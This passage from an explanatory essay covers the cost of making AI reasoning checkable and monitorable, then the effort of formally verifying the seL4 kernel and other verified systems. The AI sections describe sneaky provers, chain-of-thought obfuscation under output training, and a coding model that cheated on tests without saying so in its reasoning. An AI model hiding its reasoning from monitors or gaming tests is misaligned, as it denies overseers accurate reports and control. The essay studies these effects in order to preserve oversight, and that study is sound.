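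More accurate models also tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, as it was among the most accurate models and helped the most. How much a model helped is relevant to checking because, in mathematics and logic, it partly predicted how well weak models could verify the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues compared existing models and did not train any to be legible, so the correlation doesn't measure how much capability is lost by such training. It does suggest testing Kim and Lee's shorter translations on readers before calling them more legible.

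An explainer can also train directly on whether its explanations help the reader. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a problem and its correct solution, and asked only for an explanation connecting them. The reward increased with the probability that a student model assigned to the correct solution after reading the explanation. That reward alone could have encouraged the explainer to simply state the answer, so a second term penalized steps that the student would find improbable given only the question and the explanation so far.

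Students then trained on these explanations. The comparison was with students who had learned from edited reasoning by far larger models.

| Student | Before training | Larger models' reasoning | Purpose-trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The scores are averages over two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test. They support the idea that explaining is a separate skill, which a model can learn without being the best solver. But Cetin and colleagues always supplied a correct solution, and their students were learning from the explanations, not deciding whether to believe them. An explainer that makes every solution seem probable, even wrong ones, would mislead a verifier.

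Rewriting finished reasoning has also worked better than adjusting it through reinforcement learning. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains a model to give reasoning that reveals what drives its answers, so that a second model can predict how it would respond to altered questions. On kinds of alteration not used in training, rewriting scored 81%, while reinforcement learning alone levelled off at about 67%. Rewriting left the length almost unchanged (133 words, down from 137), while reinforcement learning increased it to 187. On a harder set of questions, rewriting succeeded only 70–80% of the time after ten attempts. The aim was faithfulness to the model's reasoning, so the result shows that rewriting is an effective way to shape a text, but not that it makes mistakes easier to find.

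### Can one model do both jobs?

If using one text for solving and explaining causes the tax, any method that keeps a single text should show it. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) provides a test. Two models write each solution together, and a coin flip at every word decides whether the stronger model, which is in training, or a weaker frozen one writes next. The stronger model learns only from solutions that end in the right answer, so training favors writing that the weaker model can continue.

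On school mathematics, the stronger model started at 39% accuracy and the weaker one at 24%. The stronger model used a special notation for sums that its partner didn't. Within 20 updates it had dropped the notation completely, and its accuracy had fallen to 33%. West and colleagues attribute this drop to the training algorithm, which discarded failed attempts and so favoured easier problems, rather than to a legibility tax. When they trained the stronger model alone with the same algorithm, its accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%, even though it kept the notation.

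The loss disappeared with a better algorithm. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with an untrained version of itself as the partner. Alone, the trained model did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. When model and partner took turns writing whole steps, with four attempts at each problem, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary one.

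Being easy to continue is a weaker property than being checkable. These experiments included no attempt to fool the weaker model, and Jiao and colleagues note that a pair can succeed without the weaker partner understanding anything, for instance if the stronger one repairs its errors. The weaker partner was also the same model before training, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' prover had a thousand times the verifier's compute. Even so, a single text served both purposes here without a measurable loss. This makes it less plausible that the loss in the original game comes only from using one text for both. The cause may instead lie in the parts of that game that tandem training lacks, namely the sneaky role and the reward for convincingness.

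For some tasks, solving and explaining are nearly the same thing. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs for a learned verifier to grade and earns reward for finding and fixing flaws before it submits. A proof with a gap is a wrong answer, so training the model to write checkable proofs largely amounts to training it to write correct ones.

A private scratchpad inside one model may protect the reasoning less well than a separate solver. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that training a model on judgments of its final output alone can still change its private reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well, and training also reinforces whatever reasoning came before a rewarded output. That work concerns the concealment of bad behaviour, but a verifier's preferences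 in mathematics could presumably shape the private reasoning in the same two ways. They can't affect a frozen solver, because training the translator doesn't change the solver's weights.

### Questions in place of explanations

A translator writes one text, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. In an interactive proof, an idea from complexity theory, the verifier can ask questions and sometimes needs no explanation. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses a classic example about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A prover claims that two graphs have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points, and asks which graph it came from. A powerful prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy could have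 come from either graph. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

The prover never has to show how it recognizes the graphs, so its method can be completely illegible. In complexity theory, a verifier with limited time can check problems in the class NP, those whose solutions have short proofs, from a single message. If the verifier can ask questions over many messages and use some randomness, it can in principle check every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This class is called PSPACE, and researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

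Trained language models have gained less from this than the theory might suggest. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, GPT-4o acted as the prover and discussed Python programs with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which had to decide whether each program was correct. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, verifiers using the best forms of conversation were around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

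Part of that gain came from a weak baseline, because the lone verifier had learned to reject too many programs. When the researchers corrected this by sometimes substituting the true verdict during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the accuracy of the conversations changed only slightly. The prover in this experiment, like a translator, argued about code that already existed. It didn't have to solve the problems itself, so the result can't measure a legibility tax.

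Dialogue also can't make up for a verifier's lack of knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (2026) ran prover-verifier dialogues between models without special training. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines, the verifier's verdicts were little better than chance, which the paper attributes to a lack of subject knowledge. Using a separate explainer preserves the solver's accuracy on such questions, but the verifier must still be able to judge each step.

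## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning readable?

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which helps overseers see how they approach a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a monitor reading this text detects misbehaviour far better than one that sees only the model's actions and outputs.

Such a monitor requires less of the text than a verifier does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and its coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed. A text can meet both criteria without proving the answer correct. Keeping reasoning readable should therefore reduce accuracy less than making solutions checkable, and the few measurements so far mostly support this.

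### Keeping to one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made the next model more readable. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. Then, during reinforcement learning, it added a language-consistency reward:

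words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought.

DeepSeek tested how this reward affects performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the model from mixing languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek shows the size of that loss only on a chart. R1 itself is nearly a hundred times larger than the test model.

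The arithmetic of the reward may explain why the loss was small, although DeepSeek doesn't make this argument. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question, subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and take two answers at a time:

| Pair of answers | Rewards | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Right with 95% target words; wrong with 100% | 1.95; 1.00 | +1; −1 |
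| Right with 95% target words; right with 100% | 1.95; 2.00 | −1; +1 |

Correctness decides which answer scores higher, and language matters only when both answers are right or both are wrong. A wrong answer in perfect English could at best tie with a right answer that contained no English. Under Kirchner and colleagues' main reward, by contrast, a convincing wrong answer could beat an unconvincing right one.

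The reward counts only words, though, so English gibberish would earn the full reward. DeepSeek measured the capability lost by writing in one language, which is only part of being understandable.

How much capability is lost by keeping reasoning readable probably depends on the language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning pulls a model's reasoning back towards whichever language dominated its original training text. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output solved 92% of four-person logic puzzles in English, 82% in French, 50% in Japanese and 43% in Arabic. These are the languages of the questions, so some of the gap may come from misunderstanding the puzzles. Still, requiring this model to reason in Arabic would presumably reduce its accuracy more than requiring English.

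### Rewarding the reasoning or rewarding the answer

When training rewards only the answer, reasoning that tends to lead to correct answers becomes more common, so the text is likely to contain steps the model uses. When training also rewards how the reasoning reads, a passage can become more common even if it doesn't help the model reach a correct answer.

Optimizing a model's reasoning for readability can do two kinds of damage. The model may drop useful steps because they read badly, which lowers its accuracy. Or it may solve problems as before but write more pleasing reasoning that no longer reflects how it solved them, so accuracy holds up but the overseer loses information. Capability benchmarks don't measure the second loss, so a small drop in accuracy is less reassuring here than when solutions are optimized for checkability.

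Rewards on reasoning don't always do this damage. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes a method for predicting whether a reward on the reasoning and a reward on the output will work together. In one test, models had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state. Rewarding them for noting the coin's state after each flip should also make the answer more accurate. The method correctly predicted how the different pairs of rewards affected monitoring.

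DeepSeek's helpfulness reward judged only R1's final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Its harmlessness reward judged both the reasoning and the summary. When DeepSeek trained on the helpfulness reward for too long, the reward kept rising but performance on competitive programming fell, even though this reward didn't judge the reasoning. The company therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in that stage of training.

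Many safety researchers would rather not train a model's reasoning directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that such training could make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. But the paper also acknowledges that developers who avoid it might give up safer reasoning and a way to supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays readable either. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning even though it had no reward for the reasoning's content. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that even training on final outputs alone can change the reasoning.

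### What shortening takes away

Long reasoning uses a lot of computing, so developers can save money by shortening it. Roytburg and colleagues cite studies in which shorter reasoning led to worse results. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measures what a monitor loses when reasoning is shortened.

Researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Another model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for clarity and for coverage. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a chain of thought rated 4 for clarity and 3 for coverage scores √(4 × 3), or about 3.46.

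Anwar and colleagues next tried to recover what the shortening had removed. They had the model attempt each question several times and rewarded reasoning that made its own answer easier to predict. Leaving aside an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward is

log(*p*<sub>own</sub> / *p*<sub>avg</sub>),

where *p*<sub>own</sub> is the answer's probability given the reasoning that came before it, and *p*<sub>avg</sub> is its average probability given the reasoning from each of the attempts. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, its reasoning would add no information and the reward would be zero.

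This training uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to satisfy one. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which answers follow from given reasoning, which makes it harder to develop a private code.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Lost score recovered by retraining | Length savings given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 19.8% |
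| Broad academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 17.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 27.5% |

Retraining preserved or improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME, but it made the model's reasoning longer. This was a good tradeoff on the first two tests, where retraining recovered around half of the lost score and gave up less than a fifth of the reduction in length. On AIME, it gave up a larger share of the reduction in length than it recovered of the lost score. If the AIME score falls steadily as the reasoning gets shorter, shortening the reasoning less might have worked about as well as retraining.

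The scores are limited evidence. They were close to the top of the scale even for the shortened reasoning, and reasoning can look complete without being what produced the answer.

In a second experiment with a harder test, Anwar and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to cheat on tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. A monitor reading the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before retraining and 37.4% afterwards. When the researchers rewarded length alone, the reasoning was about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9%. The more informative reasoning also came with better performance, as 48.6% of the retrained model's programs actually worked, the highest share of any version in the comparison.

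*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports only a weak and inconsistent relationship between capability and monitorability across the models and subjects it covers. One 1.5-billion-parameter model became highly monitorable after training on instruction-following data but lost a substantial amount of performance. The training data, rather than the monitorability, may have caused that loss.

### Using a smaller model for longer

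Developers can also get more informative reasoning by choosing a smaller model, without training the reasoning itself. A larger model does more computing for each word it writes, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text. A smaller model may reach the same answer by writing out more of its thinking.

To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models, using up to about 100 times as much computing power for the initial training of some as for others. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how well a monitor could predict the models' behaviour at equal levels of capability. It found that a smaller model thinking for longer could often match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor.

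OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two different quantities in this swap. One is the extra computing the smaller model needs to match the larger one. The other is the capability lost by giving that extra computing to the smaller model instead of letting the larger one think for longer. OpenAI describes this loss as small. Its announcement shows the computing multipliers on a chart but not in the text.

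An invented example shows how the first quantity works. The computing an answer takes is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of words it writes. Suppose a large model needs 500 words, and a model a tenth of its size needs 15,000. The smaller model writes 30 times as much with a tenth of the computing per word, so it uses three times the computing in total, a tax of 200% in Leike's unit. If it needed only 5,000 words, there would be no tax, but the user might still wait longer. OpenAI's comparison leaves out that wait.

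Swapping in a smaller model with extra computing works only where that model can catch up. If a task needs the largest model at full effort, choosing the smaller one means accepting less capability. The evidence is also limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, one model was noticeably out of line with the rest, and the capability tests resembled the training problems.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask the model follow-up questions about an answer it has already given, such as whether it relied on a hint. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had originally reasoned little. Most of the benefit came from the models' reasoning about the follow-up questions, and less from their replies. As with a separate translator, the extra compute is needed only for the answers overseers decide to inspect.

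### Reasoning that models don't write down

All these methods depend on the model needing to write down its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines how that need is changing by tracking how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains.

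The first ability, reasoning without writing, improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lowering it is the main aim of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second ability. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

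draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects results that link lower perplexity to better performance without written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models and reports that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

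One of the architectural changes is looping, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next word, which adds computation without adding text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two such models at four and eight loops. On most tasks, the amount of written reasoning stayed about the same, and changes in its length did not significantly predict changes in monitorability. An overseer therefore can't use the length of the text to judge how much a monitor will learn from it.

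This trend increases the capability lost by keeping reasoning readable, in a way that DeepSeek's small coding loss doesn't measure. Better pretraining makes a model more capable but less reliant on written reasoning, so a developer who wanted to maintain that reliance might have to give up some of the improvement. The monitorability tax could also rise. If large models get better at answering with little written reasoning, a smaller model will have to write more to match them, unless it improves just as quickly.

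## How much work did it take to prove an operating-system kernel correct?

The experiments on language models mostly measured lost capability. Software has better records of effort overhead, the extra work of producing a checkable result. Some of the most detailed records are for a kernel called seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. A research group in Sydney reported spending about 2 person-years building seL4 and about 20 proving it correct.

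seL4 is small, because its designers left jobs such as driving disks and network cards to ordinary programs outside the kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the group behind the project, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in 2009. The first complete proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C.

### What the group proved

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe three versions of the kernel:

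- The abstract specification describes what the kernel does when a program makes a request or a device needs attention, but not how it does it.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The group wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into the language of their proof software, Isabelle.
- The C code is the kernel people actually run. Programmers wrote it by hand from the prototype, because Haskell programs need support software much bigger than the kernel and unsuited to precise timing.

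Suppose the kernel has to choose which program runs next. An abstract specification might require only that the chosen program be ready to run. An executable specification might add that the kernel searches a set of queues in order of priority, and the C code would carry out that search with arrays and pointers.

The group then proved that the abstract specification allows everything the executable specification can do, and that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do. Together, these proofs imply that the C code never does anything the abstract specification rules out. A later project took about 2 person-years to extend the result to the machine code compiled from the C.

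People wrote both main proofs, and Isabelle checked every step. Most of the difficulty was in proving invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. For example, the kernel keeps some queues as linked lists, in which each entry points to its neighbours. If entry A points forward to B, then B must point back to A. Any kernel code that writes to memory could break the list by accident, so the group had to prove that none of it does, including code that doesn't manage the queue.

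Proving invariants took 80% of the effort in the first proof, which linked the two specifications. Showing that the specifications correspond took only 20%. The second proof was much quicker because the executable specification was already close to the C code and because the group could reuse the invariants instead of proving new ones about C.

### Where the person-years went

| Work | Person-years |
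|---|---|
| Design and Haskell prototype | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| **Building the kernel** | **2.2** |
| Reusable tools, libraries and frameworks | 9 |
| The two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 8 |
| Proof linking the executable specification to C | 3 |
| **Proving the kernel correct** | **20.5** |

Nearly half of the proof effort went into work that other projects could use, such as a precise mathematical account of what C programs do. The proofs about seL4 itself took about 11 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected that proving a similar kernel correct with the same methods would take only 6 person-years, or about 8 including building the kernel.

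They put the cost at $362 per line of code for the whole 22.7 person-years and $127 for the 8 they expected next time. Both are well below the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a demanding security certification that doesn't require a proof about the code itself. (An earlier paper by the group gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which Klein and colleagues call an embarrassing typo.)

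The figures in the table are rough, conservative estimates. The group counted effort week by week only for some later work. Earlier reports also used a larger total of 25 person-years, which Klein (2010) broke down into 12 for verifying the kernel, 10 for frameworks, 2 for design and a few months for writing and testing the C code. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein put the cost of all 25 person-years at about $700 per line. The 2014 figure is about half that for nearly the same amount of work, so most of the difference must come from how the group priced a person-year or counted lines.

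Once the group had the correctness proof, further proofs took less work. They could prove many security properties about the abstract specification, which is much simpler than the code, and the correctness proof guaranteed that the same properties held for the C code. Proving that programs can't change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the group estimated for a proof directly about the code. Proving that they can't read data without permission took 40.7 person-months, almost half of which went into removing choices that the abstract specification had left open and repairing the existing proofs to match.

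### One project, several ratios

These accounts give very different answers to how much extra work a proof takes:

| Work counted | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5: the whole correctness proof | 2.2: recorded work of building | about 9 |
| 11: the proof without the tools | 2.2: recorded work of building | 5 |
| 20: the whole correctness proof, rounded | 4: a cost model's estimate for building | 5 |
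| 6: expected proof for a similar kernel | 2.2: recorded work of building | about 3 |
| 8: expected proof plus building | 4: a cost model's estimate for building | 2 |

A group that has to invent its tools faces a ratio of about 9 to 1. If the tools already exist, the recorded figures give a fairer ratio of 11 to 2.2, or 5 to 1.

The often-cited ratio of 20 to 4 person-years also comes to 5, but only by coincidence. The 20 includes work on the tools, and the 4 is an estimate from SLOCCount, a program that uses the number of lines of code to estimate how much work they would take to write. The group recorded only 2.2 person-years for building the kernel. The whole proof therefore took nine times as much work as the kernel, not five times as much, as readers will think if they take the 4 for recorded work.

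The 8 person-years include building the kernel, so the ratio of 2 means that the verified kernel takes twice as much total work as an ordinary one. The same calculation using the recorded work gives 22.7 to 2.2, or about 10. Both figures behind the ratio of 2 are estimates, since the 8 is a forecast and the 4 comes from a model.

The baseline should arguably still be higher than 2.2 person-years. A team in Karlsruhe spent about 6 person-years on a new microkernel called Pistachio, even with experience from an earlier one. Against that baseline, the 11 person-years of seL4-specific proof give a ratio of just under 2. Klein and colleagues think their Haskell prototype saved work, and they recommend the method even to teams that don't plan a proof. Some of the saving may also have come from the proof, which exposed errors that an ordinary team would have had to find by testing. A ratio of 3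 to 5 seems most defensible for a team that has the tools and builds as efficiently as Klein's, since that team recorded a ratio of 5 and expected 3 next time.

Members of the group have quoted different ratios. In his *Proof Engineering* slides, Klein (2016) put the cost at two to three times that of high-quality embedded software (the kind built into devices). *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, a later review by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives a ratio of about five and cites the 2014 accounts.

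One article put the ratio at 25 to 1, compared with software developed without verification, testing or quality assurance. Gernot Heiser, a member of the group, did not know where the number came from. His colleague Toby Murray (2015) suspected it came from dividing the old total of 25 person-years by the roughly one year that, as he recalled, one person was estimated to need to design and write a simple kernel. He thought it meaningless to compare verified software with "rubbish".

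### What a change costs

Once the first proof is finished, any change to the code can invalidate part of the proof. The group reruns all the proofs automatically after each change, so they know at once which parts have broken, but people have to repair them.

| Change | Time to build | Time to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New request that combines existing ones | 1 day | under a quarter of a person-month |
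| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

The large feature in the last row changed about 12% of the existing Haskell code and added another 37%. Re-verification took about a third as long as all the earlier verification. Few existing invariants needed changing, but the new code added many more, and the group had to show that the whole kernel preserved them.

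The size of a code change can be a poor guide to the work needed to re-verify it. One change, which affected less than 5% of the code, let the kernel create single-use permissions to reply to a message. Previously, the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled circumstances, and many invariants depended on that. Some conditions the new code needed turned out to be false, so the group had to rework invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. This took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. A redesign of how the kernel chooses the next program to run took another 9 person-months.

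The proof occasionally made a change easier. The programmers once cut an optimization from about 20 lines to one because an invariant showed that the rest was unnecessary. Klein and colleagues also point out that a verified kernel no longer needs implementation bug fixes, one of the most common kinds of change.

The total work of proving a program correct depends on how often the program changes. The initial effort can be spread over years of use if the program rarely changes, but if its central features keep changing, its owners have to redo parts of the proof repeatedly.

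### Why bigger programs may cost disproportionately more

Invariants might also make proof effort grow faster than the program. Someone has to check that each feature preserves each invariant, so a kernel with 10 features and 10 invariants needs 100 checks. Doubling both to 20 quadruples the number of checks to 400.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved. Matichuk (2018) describes the data in full in *Automation for Proof Engineering*. The data cover 15,018 statements and more than 215,000 lines of proof from six projects. Four of the projects were parts of the seL4 verification, and two came from a public archive of Isabelle proofs.

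Matichuk measured the size of a statement by counting the distinct definitions needed to write it out in full, including the definitions those depend on. He measured the size of its proof by counting the lines needed to state and prove it, including the lines for every earlier result from the same project that the proof relied on.

The first measure can make a simple statement look complicated. "The kernel's state is either valid or not valid" could depend on hundreds of definitions through the word "valid", yet it is true whatever "valid" means. Matichuk therefore also calculated an "idealised" size, which leaves out definitions that the proof never uses. A quadratic curve then accounted for between 69% and 94% of the variation in proof length, depending on the project. With the raw sizes, the range was 15% to 85%. (The thesis's text gives 73% as the lowest idealised figure, but its table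 lists 69.4% for one project.)

For the part of seL4 that proves invariants of the abstract specification, the fitted curve is approximately

lines of proof = 0.043*s*² − 4.4*s* + 100,

where *s* is the idealised size. A statement with 475 definitions should need about 7,700 lines, while one with 950 should need about 34,700. Twice the size therefore means about four and a half times the proof. The main theorem in this part had an idealised size of 949 and took 32,214 lines, so the curve comes fairly close.

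The curve is less useful for predicting how much work a new project will take. The number in front of *s*² ranged from 0.006 to 4.1 across the six projects, so a curve from one project is a poor guide to the next. Calculating the idealised size also requires a finished proof, so it can't be done in time for a forecast. Because the length of each proof includes the earlier results it relies on, many of the 15,018 data points include some of the same lines, and the fit may look firmer than it would with that many independent proofs.

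The pattern also does not hold for mathematics in general. Fermat's Last Theorem has a very short statement, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. The group's review cites a wider study of the Isabelle archive, in which the quadratic curve fitted well for only about 50 of roughly 200 entries. Software verification was the most common subject among the best fits. This makes sense if most of the work in verifying software is checking many properties against many pieces of code, rather than solving one hard problem.

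Two other findings connect proof length to effort and code length. Staples and Jeffery (2014) found that, in nine projects related to seL4, effort rose roughly in proportion to lines of proof. The group also found a linear relationship between the length of each kernel request's specification and the length of the C code that carries it out. If all three relationships hold, the effort of proving a program correct grows with the square of the program's length. The studies measured size in different ways, so *Provably Trustworthy Systems* treats this as an indication that still needs testing.

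If effort does grow this way, the ratio of proof effort to building effort rises with the size of the program. The seL4-specific proof took 11 person-years, and building the kernel took 2.2. A kernel ten times as long and just as interconnected would take 1,100 person-years to prove correct and, if building work grows in proportion to length, 22 to build. The ratio would rise from 5 to 50. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows why a ratio measured on 8,700 lines can't simply be applied to a much larger program.

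### Comparing and dividing programs

For the same reason, comparing lines of proof per line of code, a common measure of efficiency in verification, can be misleading. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) points out that seL4 has about 19 lines of hand-written proof per line of code, while SeKVM, another verified system, has only about 6. (This counts 165,000 lines of proof for seL4, since the usual figure of 200,000 includes some generated by software.) But seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's. Squaring that ratio would predict a proof 8.3 times as long, and seL4's is 6.9 times as long. SeKVM's lower ratio of proof to code is therefore not evidence of a more efficient method, since its smaller specification could explain the whole difference.

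The ratio also depends on how much people choose to prove. Suppose a program sorts a list of numbers. Proving that the output is in order and has the right length is fairly easy, but a program that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. A stronger specification also requires every number in the output to come from the input. Even then, the program could turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. To rule that out, the specification must require each number to appear equally often in both lists. Each requirement makes the proof longer without changing the code.

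Engineers may be able to avoid quadratic growth by dividing a program into independent parts. If proving a specification of size *S* takes effort proportional to *S*², then splitting it into *k* equal parts reduces the total to

*k* × (*S*/*k*)² = *S*²/*k*.

Proving ten independent parts correct would take a tenth of the effort of proving the whole. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the parts' specifications add up to more than the original specification and someone also has to prove that the parts work together.

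This approach probably wouldn't have helped much with seL4, because almost every part of the kernel interacts with the others. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* jokingly defines a microkernel as what is left after removing all the easy bits. Klein expected ordinary applications to be easier to divide into separate parts, although he thought it infeasible at the time to prove the full correctness of systems with millions of lines of code.

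His alternative was to design systems so that most of the code doesn't need a proof. One such system connects a terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It runs copies of Linux, each around a million lines long, and is designed to stay secure even if they are hostile. seL4 confines each copy to one network, and before the user switches to the other network, a small program wipes everything the copy could have stored. The security argument relies only on the kernel and that program, which is about 2,000 lines long.

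## Did proofs get cheaper before AI could write them?

Gligor, Perrig and Basin (2023), in *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security*, argue that proofs got much cheaper before AI could write them. They compare the cost per line of code of four verified systems: $362 for seL4; $225 for a small kernel that keeps programs' input and output apart; $128 for Ironclad, a set of secure applications; and under $40 for EverCrypt, a library of encryption routines. They concede that the systems differ in complexity and the teams in skill, but they call the trend "unmistakable".

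Listing the figures in that order makes the fall look steadier than it was. In slides for a talk on the paper, Gligor and colleagues date seL4 to 2013, Ironclad to 2014 and the other two systems to 2020. The cost therefore fell to $128 within a year, but six years later one system cost $225 and another $40. Four figures that vary this much can't settle whether proofs got cheaper, so it helps to look at more systems.

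### The wider record

Engineers were verifying working software long before seL4. Matra Transport used the B method to write the safety software for the driverless trains of Paris Métro Line 14, which opened in 1998. Its engineers started from a mathematical description and refined it step by step until a tool could translate it into code. In 2003 the British firm Praxis built Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room, for the US National Security Agency. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy developed CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behavior.

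CertiKOS is a kernel from Yale University. In *Ironclad Apps*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014) describe a full stack of verified software, from a kernel and drivers up to four applications. Several of them later built IronFleet, which coordinates groups of computers. The encryption libraries EverCrypt and HACL\* came out of Project Everest, a Microsoft-led collaboration to verify the software behind secure web connections. The newest system here is Atmosphere, a microkernel by Chen and Li (2025).

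The last column of the table uses a rate of $300,000 for every person-year, which is the rate Gligor and colleagues give for the input/output kernel. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| System | Year | Lines of code | Lines of proof per line of code | Person-years | Cost per line at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Line 14 | 1998 | 86,000 | – | 0.6 (manual proofs only) | – |
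| Tokeneer | 2003 | 9,900 | 0.2 | 1.2 | $36 |
| CompCert | 2009 | 5,900 | 5.4 | 3 | $150 |
| Ironclad | 2014 | 7,000 | 4.8 | 3 | $130 |
| CertiKOS (first version) | 2015 | 3,000 | – | under 1 | under $100 |
| IronFleet | 2015 | 5,100 | 7.7 | 3.7 | $220 |
| EverCrypt | 2020 | 43,900 | 2.8 (all source) | 4 | $27 |
| Input/output kernel | 2020 | about 4,400 | – | about 3 | $225 |
| HACL\* | 2025 | 135,000 | 1.8 (all source) | – | – |
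| Atmosphere | 2025 | 6,000 | 3.3 | under 2.5 | under $125 |

The teams counted their own hours and lines, and not all in the same way. For EverCrypt and HACL\*, the ratio compares everything people wrote, including the programs themselves, with the code that tools generated from it. The size and effort of the input/output kernel are inferred from its cost and from Gligor and colleagues' remark that it is about half the size of seL4.

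Tokeneer in 2003 and EverCrypt in 2020 had the two lowest costs per line, which were about equal, but Praxis proved much less about Tokeneer. The proofs showed that the code would never hit certain runtime errors, such as dividing by zero, and that it had a few security properties. Unlike EverCrypt's proofs, they did not show that the program did everything its specification required.

### Why seL4 cost so much and EverCrypt so little

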